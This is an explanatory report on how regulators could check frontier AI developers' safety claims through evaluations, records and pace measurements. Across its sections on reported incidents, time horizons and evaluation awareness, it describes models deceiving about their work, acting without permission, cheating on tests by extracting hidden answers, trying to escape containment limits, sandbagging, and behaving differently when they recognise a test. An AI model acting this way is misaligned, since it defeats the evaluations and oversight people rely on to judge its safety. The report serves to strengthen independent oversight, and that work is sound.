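# How regulators could check AI developers' safety claims when data on capabilities and pace are missing

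## What developers claim, and what outsiders cannot see

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. They publish many safety claims, which are statements about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, how much risk remains, and how fast the company's own development is moving. The company that makes a safety claim usually also holds the data that could show it to be wrong, which makes the claim hard for a regulator to check.

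Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) notes in favour of this approach that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. But they also hold most of the test results and logs, and a verifier who sees only what a company chose to publish can do little more than check it for consistency.

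### The documents and the people who check them

Developers make safety claims mainly in three kinds of document. One is the safety framework, a company's standing policy on dangerous capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares three of these policies. It describes their conditions for halting development when precautions fall short, and their tests meant to bring out everything a model can do. The policies are built around thresholds, which are levels of capability or acceleration at which the developer has said it will apply stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and models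 at Critical also need them during development. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the laws of California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The framework's risk process applies to models that the company has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to models deployed internally.

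A developer publishes a system card alongside a new model, with the results of its tests. A risk report is broader and presents a written argument, with evidence, about the risks of a developer's models and its development work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers an unreleased model, which outsiders know only as "Model 2".

A regulator is a public body with legal powers over companies. An evaluator is an outside body that tests models or assesses risks, with or without a fixed standard. An auditor checks claims or conduct against stated criteria and reports whether the company meets them. METR's work on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 shows the difference between an evaluator and an auditor, two terms people often treat as the same. METR (2026) spent 10 business days testing the model on five tasks through an API, the interface through which outside software sends queries,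 and took no payment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. An auditor would have checked whether Anthropic complied with its policies, but METR stated that it did not mean to verify compliance with any specific threshold in them.

Outside evaluators work under different terms from one evaluation to the next. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, which is more than most outsiders see. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the work.

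An auditor also needs criteria, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of frontier AI. Partial standards do exist, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions two. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, and STREAM covers what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. Going by those descriptions, they cover how to test and report but don't set a limit on acceptable risk.

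### Four kinds of claim

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains an example of every kind of safety claim relevant here.

The first is that a capability is below a threshold. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. It does so because the model differed only modestly from an earlier one, Claude Mythos 5.1, and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. The claim about Opus 5.5 therefore depends on whether the earlier judgement about Mythos 5.1 was correct. It also depends on elicitation, the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that testers use to bring out what a model can do, because too little of it can make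 a capable model look harmless.

Developers also claim that their safeguards work. Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 as comparably robust to those on Claude Fable 5.1, and says it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards in a serious way. Outsiders lack a figure for the effort spent searching, which matters because finding none after a thousand hours of skilled attack is much stronger evidence than finding none after ten.

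Developers may also claim that the overall risk is low. Anthropic, for example, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims that its developer did not intend) as low. This judgement rests on capability tests, safeguard tests and a theory of how things could go wrong, and no single measurement could settle it. The rating can change even if the model does not. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low. In the later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it changed the rating from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

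The last kind of claim is that development has not accelerated past a stated rate. Anthropic writes that its internal measures "do not show" a 2× speed-up in the pace of development that is both "sustained" and "AI-attributable". Anyone with good enough access to a model can test claims about its capabilities, but an outsider cannot verify this claim by querying Opus 5.5, because it concerns the company's pace of development over a period of time.

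### The missing data

The public may never have used a company's most capable model. If outsiders have scores only for released models, their information about the frontier is out of date and will not yet reflect a recent jump in the rate of progress. Publishing a series of scores does not fully solve this. OpenAI has released figures for how well its successive models predict text, and proposes that measure, together with other evaluations, as a basis for industry-wide limits. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), those figures come from the company's internal code, and third parties cannot verify them.

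Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A new model may be better simply because the company used more compute to train it. Without compute figures, an outsider cannot tell a company whose AI is speeding up its research from one that bought more chips. Rivals, however, would learn from the same figures how much compute a given result takes.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Outsiders rarely learn when it began, how many people use the model or what permissions it has. Yet Anthropic argues in its August report that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it examines is less likely to come from external use than from internal use, which the public sees less of. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.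 That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it without the logs. Developers have a decent security reason for withholding the details, since knowing what an internal agent can reach and what the monitors miss would help an attacker.

Claims about acceleration depend most directly on the share of research that AI does, but even the developer may have little data on it. Anthropic supported its February 2026 risk report with a survey of internal model use. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section and objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. Readers need the breakdown of answers to catch such an error.

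Failed tests tend to reach the public as anecdotes. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead on tasks without asking for permission. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, rightly credits OpenAI for publicizing the problem. But the quoted account includes no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the regression was, or whether earlier models that OpenAI released had come close to failing the same tests. If a company publishes mostly passes, its readers will overrate both the models and the tests. There is still a reason to keep test items private, because leaked items can end up in training data, and then the test stops working.

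Incidents, where something actually went wrong, test the whole chain of reasoning behind a safety claim, including the parts nobody thought to check. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" shows how much they can affect an assessment. But disclosing incidents exposes a company to lawsuits and shows attackers where its systems are weak, so companies have a strong incentive to disclose late and briefly unless the law requires otherwise.

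Developers withhold this information for reasons of security and commercial secrecy, and because they do not want to help rivals. The last reason has merit if a race between developers is itself dangerous, because publishing ways to speed up research would then be dangerous too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR had a high level of access, opens by stating that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential material "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions also protect a commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose they served. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

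All of these are reasons against publishing the data. They are much weaker reasons against showing the data to a regulator in confidence.

### What makes a claim checkable

More data would not help regulators check a claim that is too vague to test. A checkable claim must specify a defined quantity, a threshold to compare it with, the models and dates it covers, the evidence behind it, and a result that would refute it.

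A figure from the launch of Opus 5.5 lacks some of these. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries, the model tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The models are clear, and an outsider could refute the claim by rerunning the test and finding no drop. But the figure does not show how often any of the models tried. If the older models tried in 20% of runs, the new rate is about 3%, which is alarming in a system that runs all day. If they tried in 0.1% of runs, the new rate is about 0.015%. Even with the exact rate, a regulator would need a threshold to judge whether it was acceptable.

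A developer's safety claim can be correct even if its published evidence does not establish it. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but judged the report's evidence inadequate to show this. METR had other grounds for agreeing, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator that checked only whether the conclusion was right would have approved the report without learning whether to trust the next one.

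Developers are most often vague about what result would refute their claims. Anthropic's statement "We have not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" describes what the company found, so it would remain true even if an outsider found such a jailbreak tomorrow. Tests can also become too easy for their results to refute a claim. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations are fully saturated, meaning that models already score near the top, so the company is "going on vibes". A model that does this well on every test may be slightly or far more capable than the tests can measure, so its scores cannot show whether it has crossed a higher threshold.

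Safety claims made at different times can be hard to compare because developers change their thresholds. In July, Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5 system card that the model did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". In August, its Risk Report listed an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to its policy. The September summary for Opus 5.5 also denied that the model crossed the threshold, but this time included a figure, 2×. The September wording is easier to test, but readers need to compare the two versions of the policy before they can compare the two denials.

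### Safety cases

Engineers in other industries combine these elements in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries and defines them as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The main claim in a safety case covers one system in one setting. It is supported by sub-claims that together would make it true, and each of these rests on further sub-claims or on evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, saying that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to train and fine-tune, as well as to release.

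This structure lets a checker see how the claims support one another. Anthropic's August report has it too, though it is called a risk report. Its chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers. Four sub-claims support it: experience with earlier models and the company's alignment tests each make such misalignment unlikely, while experience with deliberately adversarial training and the details of how Anthropic trained these models each make it somewhat unlikely.

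None of the four supporting claims reaches "very unlikely" on its own. The parent claim follows only if the four lines of evidence are reasonably independent. Suppose that each one alone would cut the odds of hidden misalignment by a factor of three (an invented number). Four independent lines would cut them by a factor of 81, but four with the same blind spot might cut them by little more than three. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes a possible shared blind spot. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, may be more common than the company believes. That would directly weaken the alignment tests, and probably some of the evidence from experience with earlier models. The format is useful because a regulator could ask Anthropic about a shared blind spot after reading only the contents page.

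OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Several of OpenAI's agents had recently misbehaved during this stage. In August, the company had kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

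According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. On alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat at their tasks, and should track whether models recognise tests, with set levels at which training must stop. On containment, they should attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, using models from the training run itself. On monitoring, they should have live alerts that can pause a run automatically, and should store agents' transcripts in write-once form. Write-once storage may be the most valuable of these measures for an outside checker, because it preserves evidence that nobody can edit later.

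The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI partly filled that gap on 18 November, when it described safety cases as a process it had introduced and said that a model must pass a safety review before moving to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. It named its own Safety Advisory Group as the reviewer, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The requirement in the September proposal is therefore, so far, one that OpenAI imposes on itself. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, have since suggested that every developer should prove its safeguards adequate before its models pass a set capability limit. InfoCom notes that they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

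### One claim taken apart

Anthropic's statement about acceleration is among the more precise safety claims developers have made. It gives a number for a specific company, and it could be false. The table lists each part of the statement and the data an outsider would need to check it.

| Words in the claim | Data needed to test them |
|---|---|
| "pace of development" | The measure of pace; dated scores for every model, unreleased ones included; the benchmark versions and elicitation behind each score |
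| "2×" | The earlier period that counts as normal; the date at which the trend is supposed to have changed; the results for other plausible dates |
| "sustained" | How long a speed-up must last, or over how many models, before it counts |
| "AI-attributable" | Training and research compute over time; research headcount; start dates and usage logs for internal models; a record of the main advances and of who or what produced them |
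| "internal measures" | The full list of measures, including any that Anthropic dropped or that pointed the other way; raw survey answers |
| "do not show" | The margin of error on each measure; the reading at which Anthropic would have announced that it had crossed the line |

The choice of break date, which separates the earlier period from the later one, can determine whether AI progress appears to have doubled in pace. One of Anthropic's measures has been its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The slope of the score over time is the rate of progress. Acceleration is the slope after the break date divided by the slope before it. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, this ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 depending on the break date, according to hugobowne's *Section 2*, third-party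 notes on that model's system card.

According to the same notes, Anthropic answered at the time that AI had not caused the acceleration. Suppose, as a simplification, that the total speed-up is the part due to AI multiplied by the part due to everything else. If the total was 1.86, the AI part was under 2 unless something else was slowing the company down. If the total was 4.28, the AI part was under 2 only if everything else, meaning more compute, more staff and better human ideas, sped up progress by a factor of more than 2.14. That is possible, but checking it would require information about budgets, hiring and the history of particular discoveries, which benchmark scores don't contain. The ratios are for an older model, so they settle nothing about Opus 5.5, but they show that a dispute would be about how much these other causes contributed.

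The notes list four grounds for Anthropic's conclusion at the time, and checking each would require different records. The company confidently attributed the gains to human research advances, which an outsider could test only with a history of those advances. It said the measure reflects the models that came before Mythos Preview, so an outsider would need to know which models its researchers were using, and when. It argued that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity does not produce a fourfold gain in progress, and checking this would require seeing how it estimated both. It also reported that early claims of large wins due to AI did not hold up when investigated. That is reassuring if Anthropic investigated claims of human wins just as thoroughly, which an outsider could confirm only by reading the records of both.

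Anthropic also says in the Opus 5.5 system card that external testing produced findings consistent with its determination. Testing a model through an API can help show whether it could speed up research, but outsiders need the company's own records to determine whether research at Anthropic has sped up, and why. METR examined that question in October with much deeper access.

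## Measuring what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, or something close enough to it to serve as a warning. Developers rely on these tests when they claim that a model is below a threshold. Evaluators describe the harm they are worried about, choose tasks that stand in for it, set the model up to perform as well as it can, score its attempts, and compare the result with the threshold. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe.

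### From threat model to threshold

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example of the whole process. Its threat model, the evaluators' term for a description of the harm, was a catastrophic loss of control. One of METR's questions was whether Sol could fully automate AI research.

The threat model determines which tasks are relevant. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and an automated researcher would need skills in all three. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can score it. Real research is messier, and METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

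The next step is elicitation, in which METR connects the model to a harness, software that gives the model tools and manages its turns. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the harness and fix any failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then tests the model on a larger set of different tasks, so that it doesn't tailor the setup to the tasks it scores. The model attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).

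When METR scores the runs, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag any in which the model may have cheated. Several people then review the flagged runs. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to compare the result with the developer's threshold. This takes judgement, because OpenAI does not define its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement as a number of hours on METR's tasks. METR judged that Sol did not cross the threshold, but did not consider its own measurement robust. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had given it, so even this independent evaluation relied partly on the developer's figures.

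### What a failure proves

One success, such as breaking into a test network, is enough to show that a model has a capability, as long as it did not cheat or remember the answer from its training data. A model that fails may still have a capability that the test did not bring out.

The test setup can change a model's score a lot, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older messages. The same model then scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much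 output.

OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled its staff, and the company had a commercial reason to want a higher one. In a test for dangerous capabilities, however, a low score lets a company release its model with fewer precautions, so its staff have less reason to question the result. A regulator should therefore ask how hard the evaluators looked for faults in their own setup when the model failed.

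The gap between harnesses was even larger for the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. At "low" reasoning effort, the scores were 17.5% with Standard and 98.0% with Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

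Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A regulator who wants to rule out a danger should use the highest score anyone has obtained, because a person misusing the model would also pick the best available harness.

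People comparing two models need to use the same harness for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage. The two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra got 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score, but it shows failures that the 99.9% figure hid.

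### Ruling a capability out

Evaluators can never prove that a model will always fail, but they can put a limit on how often it succeeds. Suppose that a model succeeds on each attempt with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

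The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the model fails all 60 attempts, the bound is 4.9%. If its true success rate were higher than that, evaluators would see at least one success in 60 attempts more than 95% of the time.

Whether that is reassuring depends on the threat model. Someone who can easily try again, and can tell when an attempt has worked, doesn't need a high success rate. The last column of the table gives the chance that such a person succeeds at least once in 20 attempts if the true success rate equals the bound.

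| Failures, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 20 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | more than 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs of the same task usually aren't. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If 60 failures come from six runs on each of ten tasks, they could provide little more evidence than ten independent trials. The bound would then be about 26%, not 5%. A developer who reports the number of runs but not the number of tasks can therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

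Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to the setup that produced it. If the harness is bad, more runs make the estimate more precise but don't show what the model could do with a better harness. Evaluators can partly check for this by giving the model slightly easier tasks in the same setup. If it fails those too, when other evidence suggests it should pass, the setup is probably at fault.

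The bound also applies only to tasks like the ones in the test, and models' abilities are very uneven. METR (2026) found that the tasks models can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software and research, partly because models perceive images poorly. If evaluators test for cyberattack skills using tasks that require a lot of clicking through windows, a model might fail all of them and still be able to carry out the same attack from a command line.

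### The time horizon and its ceiling

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced to express AI capabilities in human terms. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then records how often the model succeeds at each task and, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as:

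probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 1 (both invented), the model has a 67% chance of completing a five-hour task, and its 80% time horizon is 2.5 hours.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, though people often take it to be how long the model can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

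METR needs tasks hard enough for the model to fail to locate the point where the curve crosses 50%, and it is running out of them. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR soon described even this suite as nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice to its results page that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable. Above 16 hours, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

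GPT-5.6 Sol made the problem much worse by cheating more than any public model that METR had evaluated with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, its standard method, Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours. If it discards them, it has no data for several of the informative long tasks, and the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

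METR's standard method of counting cheating as failure is reasonable, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task within the rules. There is also a case for counting cheating as success, because breaking into a scoring system takes skill, and in the real world a forbidden shortcut can do as much damage as an approved method. Counting cheating as failure may also hide an ability to do the task within the rules. For example, Anthropic found 11 cases in which a multi-agent version of Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the answer in an unintended way on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. When Anthropic removed the leaks and ran those problems again, the model still got eight of them right. The best solution is to close the loophole and repeat the run, but evaluators often don't have time to do this before a release.

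Time horizons would be imprecise even if no model cheated. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in its task lengths could lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. A regulator could not enforce a law that applied to models with horizons above, say, 20 hours against a model whose horizon was estimated at between 5 and 40 hours. It could still use the measure to notice a large jump in capability, or as one piece of evidence among several.

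### Faulty test items

Sometimes a test marks a correct answer as wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to change code to fix 500 problems from real software projects, and hidden tests check whether each fix works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, even though three experts had checked every problem when OpenAI created the set.

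Most of the faulty problems had tests that required some detail of the solution that the problem itself did not. In one, the tests checked for a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the problem description. Other tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. A model with only the information given in the problems would therefore have trouble scoring much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty problems may account for most of the gap between that score and 100%.

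OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen test material in training. It used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a task's ID number alone. Because contamination raises scores and tests that reject correct answers lower them, an outsider who sees only the total score can't tell how much each has affected it.

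At the time, OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the public set). Human engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%).

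If at least 27% of the tasks are broken, at most 73% are sound, so the best model's score of 80.3% must include broken tasks amounting to at least 7% of the benchmark. Some tasks had tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that models were also copying solutions from the projects' histories, and that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

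OpenAI deserves credit for publishing audits that undermined its own earlier advice. The audits matter for safety claims because OpenAI uses coding evaluations in decisions under its Preparedness Framework. When a test rejects correct work, a model looks less capable than it is, and its developer may conclude in good faith that the model is below a threshold.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is supposed to predict what a model will do in real use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes this harder. The model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In a capability test, it might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In that case, even a long run of failures would not show that the model lacks the capability.

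Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured evaluation awareness in 12 models. They showed each model transcripts from evaluations and from real use, and asked it up to five questions about which kind it was reading. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's) the newest model scored highest.

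These numbers depend on which questions researchers ask. Using the same questions for every model, instead of choosing the best ones for each, lowered the score by up to 0.08. The numbers also depend on which model wrote the real-use transcripts, because all the judges rated text from Claude models as more like real use. More importantly, Li and colleagues measured whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and a model that can do this may not do it unprompted.

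To find out whether models think about tests unprompted, developers usually search the models' written reasoning for remarks about being tested. How often these remarks appear varies widely. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% of transcripts for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested frontier models in a different set of environments, found such remarks extremely rare. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 makes them significantly more often than the company's earlier models did.

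Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of such mentions is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 recognises tests without saying so. Krywko describes an August study by the nonprofit lab Transluce in which models behaved slightly differently depending on who they believed was asking, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, says newer models no longer do.

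The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed. METR believes that models are typically aware of tests and behave better in them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* recounts that Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress this awareness, which made the model more likely to misbehave in some tests designed to tempt it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted remarks about being tested into open-weight models' reasoning, or removed them, and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

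These results may be compatible. Knecht and colleagues changed what the models wrote, while Anthropic changed something inside the model. If the written remark is only a symptom of awareness, deleting it would leave the awareness in place. The experiments also used different models and tests, so we can't yet assume that awareness ruins every evaluation or that it makes no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

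A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its capability score. *The Evaluation Differential* describes a model that guessed it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark, found the answer key and used it.

No one has a reliable solution yet. METR is considering highly realistic simulations, but doubts whether they are feasible. It is also exploring probes that read a model's internal activity for signs of reasoning about a test. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample the model when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that sampling real use doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both points are right, so a regulator would want pre-release tests as well as samples from real use.

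Better test results could be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model showed much less misbehavior, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

### The minimum record

A regulator can't remove all these faults, but it can require developers and evaluators to keep the records that would expose them. The record of an evaluation should contain at least six things.

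- The exact model version, including its reasoning setting. With the Standard harness, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 17.5% at one setting and 62.7% at another. If the developer trained the model further after the test, the record should make that clear.

- Whether the safeguards were on or off. A model that refuses to help with a virus may know perfectly well how to make one. Tests with the safeguards on are useful for checking the safeguards, but they can't rule out the capability underneath.

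- The elicitation budget, meaning the harness, tools, token limits and staff time, plus any extra training. The amount of money spent isn't enough, since Astra's best run was cheaper than its best run on the weaker harness.

- All runs, including those that the evaluators abandoned or left out of the results. Suppose that a model succeeds 5% of the time. A batch of 20 attempts will contain no successes 36% of the time. A developer who runs three batches has a 74% chance of getting at least one with no successes, and could publish only that one.

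- Full transcripts of what the model wrote and did. Checkers need these to find cheating, broken test items and remarks about being tested. Anthropic could correct its published BrowseComp scores because an improved detection system found cases that the first one had missed.

- Scoring rules that the evaluators fixed before they saw the results, including how to count cheating. Otherwise a developer with results like Sol's could choose between 11.3 hours and 270, depending on whether it wanted the model to look safe or impressive. Evaluators can still publish the alternatives, as METR did, so long as readers know which rule came first.

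## Measuring how fast AI development is moving

An evaluation describes a model on one date. To measure pace, an outsider needs a series of results obtained in the same way and a rule for converting them into a rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, divides the possible evidence into the inputs to AI research (compute, data, staff and coding agents), the process by which researchers turn these into better models, and the outputs (the improvements themselves). A regulator needs evidence of all three kinds, since a company's staff can use AI heavily without its models improving any faster.

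### The slope of the ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic has adapted to judge its own pace, puts models that took different benchmarks on one scale. Roughly, Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows a curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI estimates all three from a large table of scores. The pace of the frontier is the rate at which the highest *C* to date rises, in points per year.

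Epoch AI puts that slope at 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the slope has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% faster, though the two figures cover different periods and sets of models.

Anyone can easily calculate the slope for released models, but only the developer has scores for unreleased ones. The slope also depends on which versions of a model are counted. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points on METR's chart of Anthropic's index between unreleased models and public ones with the same dates, and took each pair to be versions of one underlying model. At the chart's recent trend of 29 points a year, such a gap equals about three weeks of progress. A three-week error is serious in a claim about the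 last quarter, though trivial in a two-year series.

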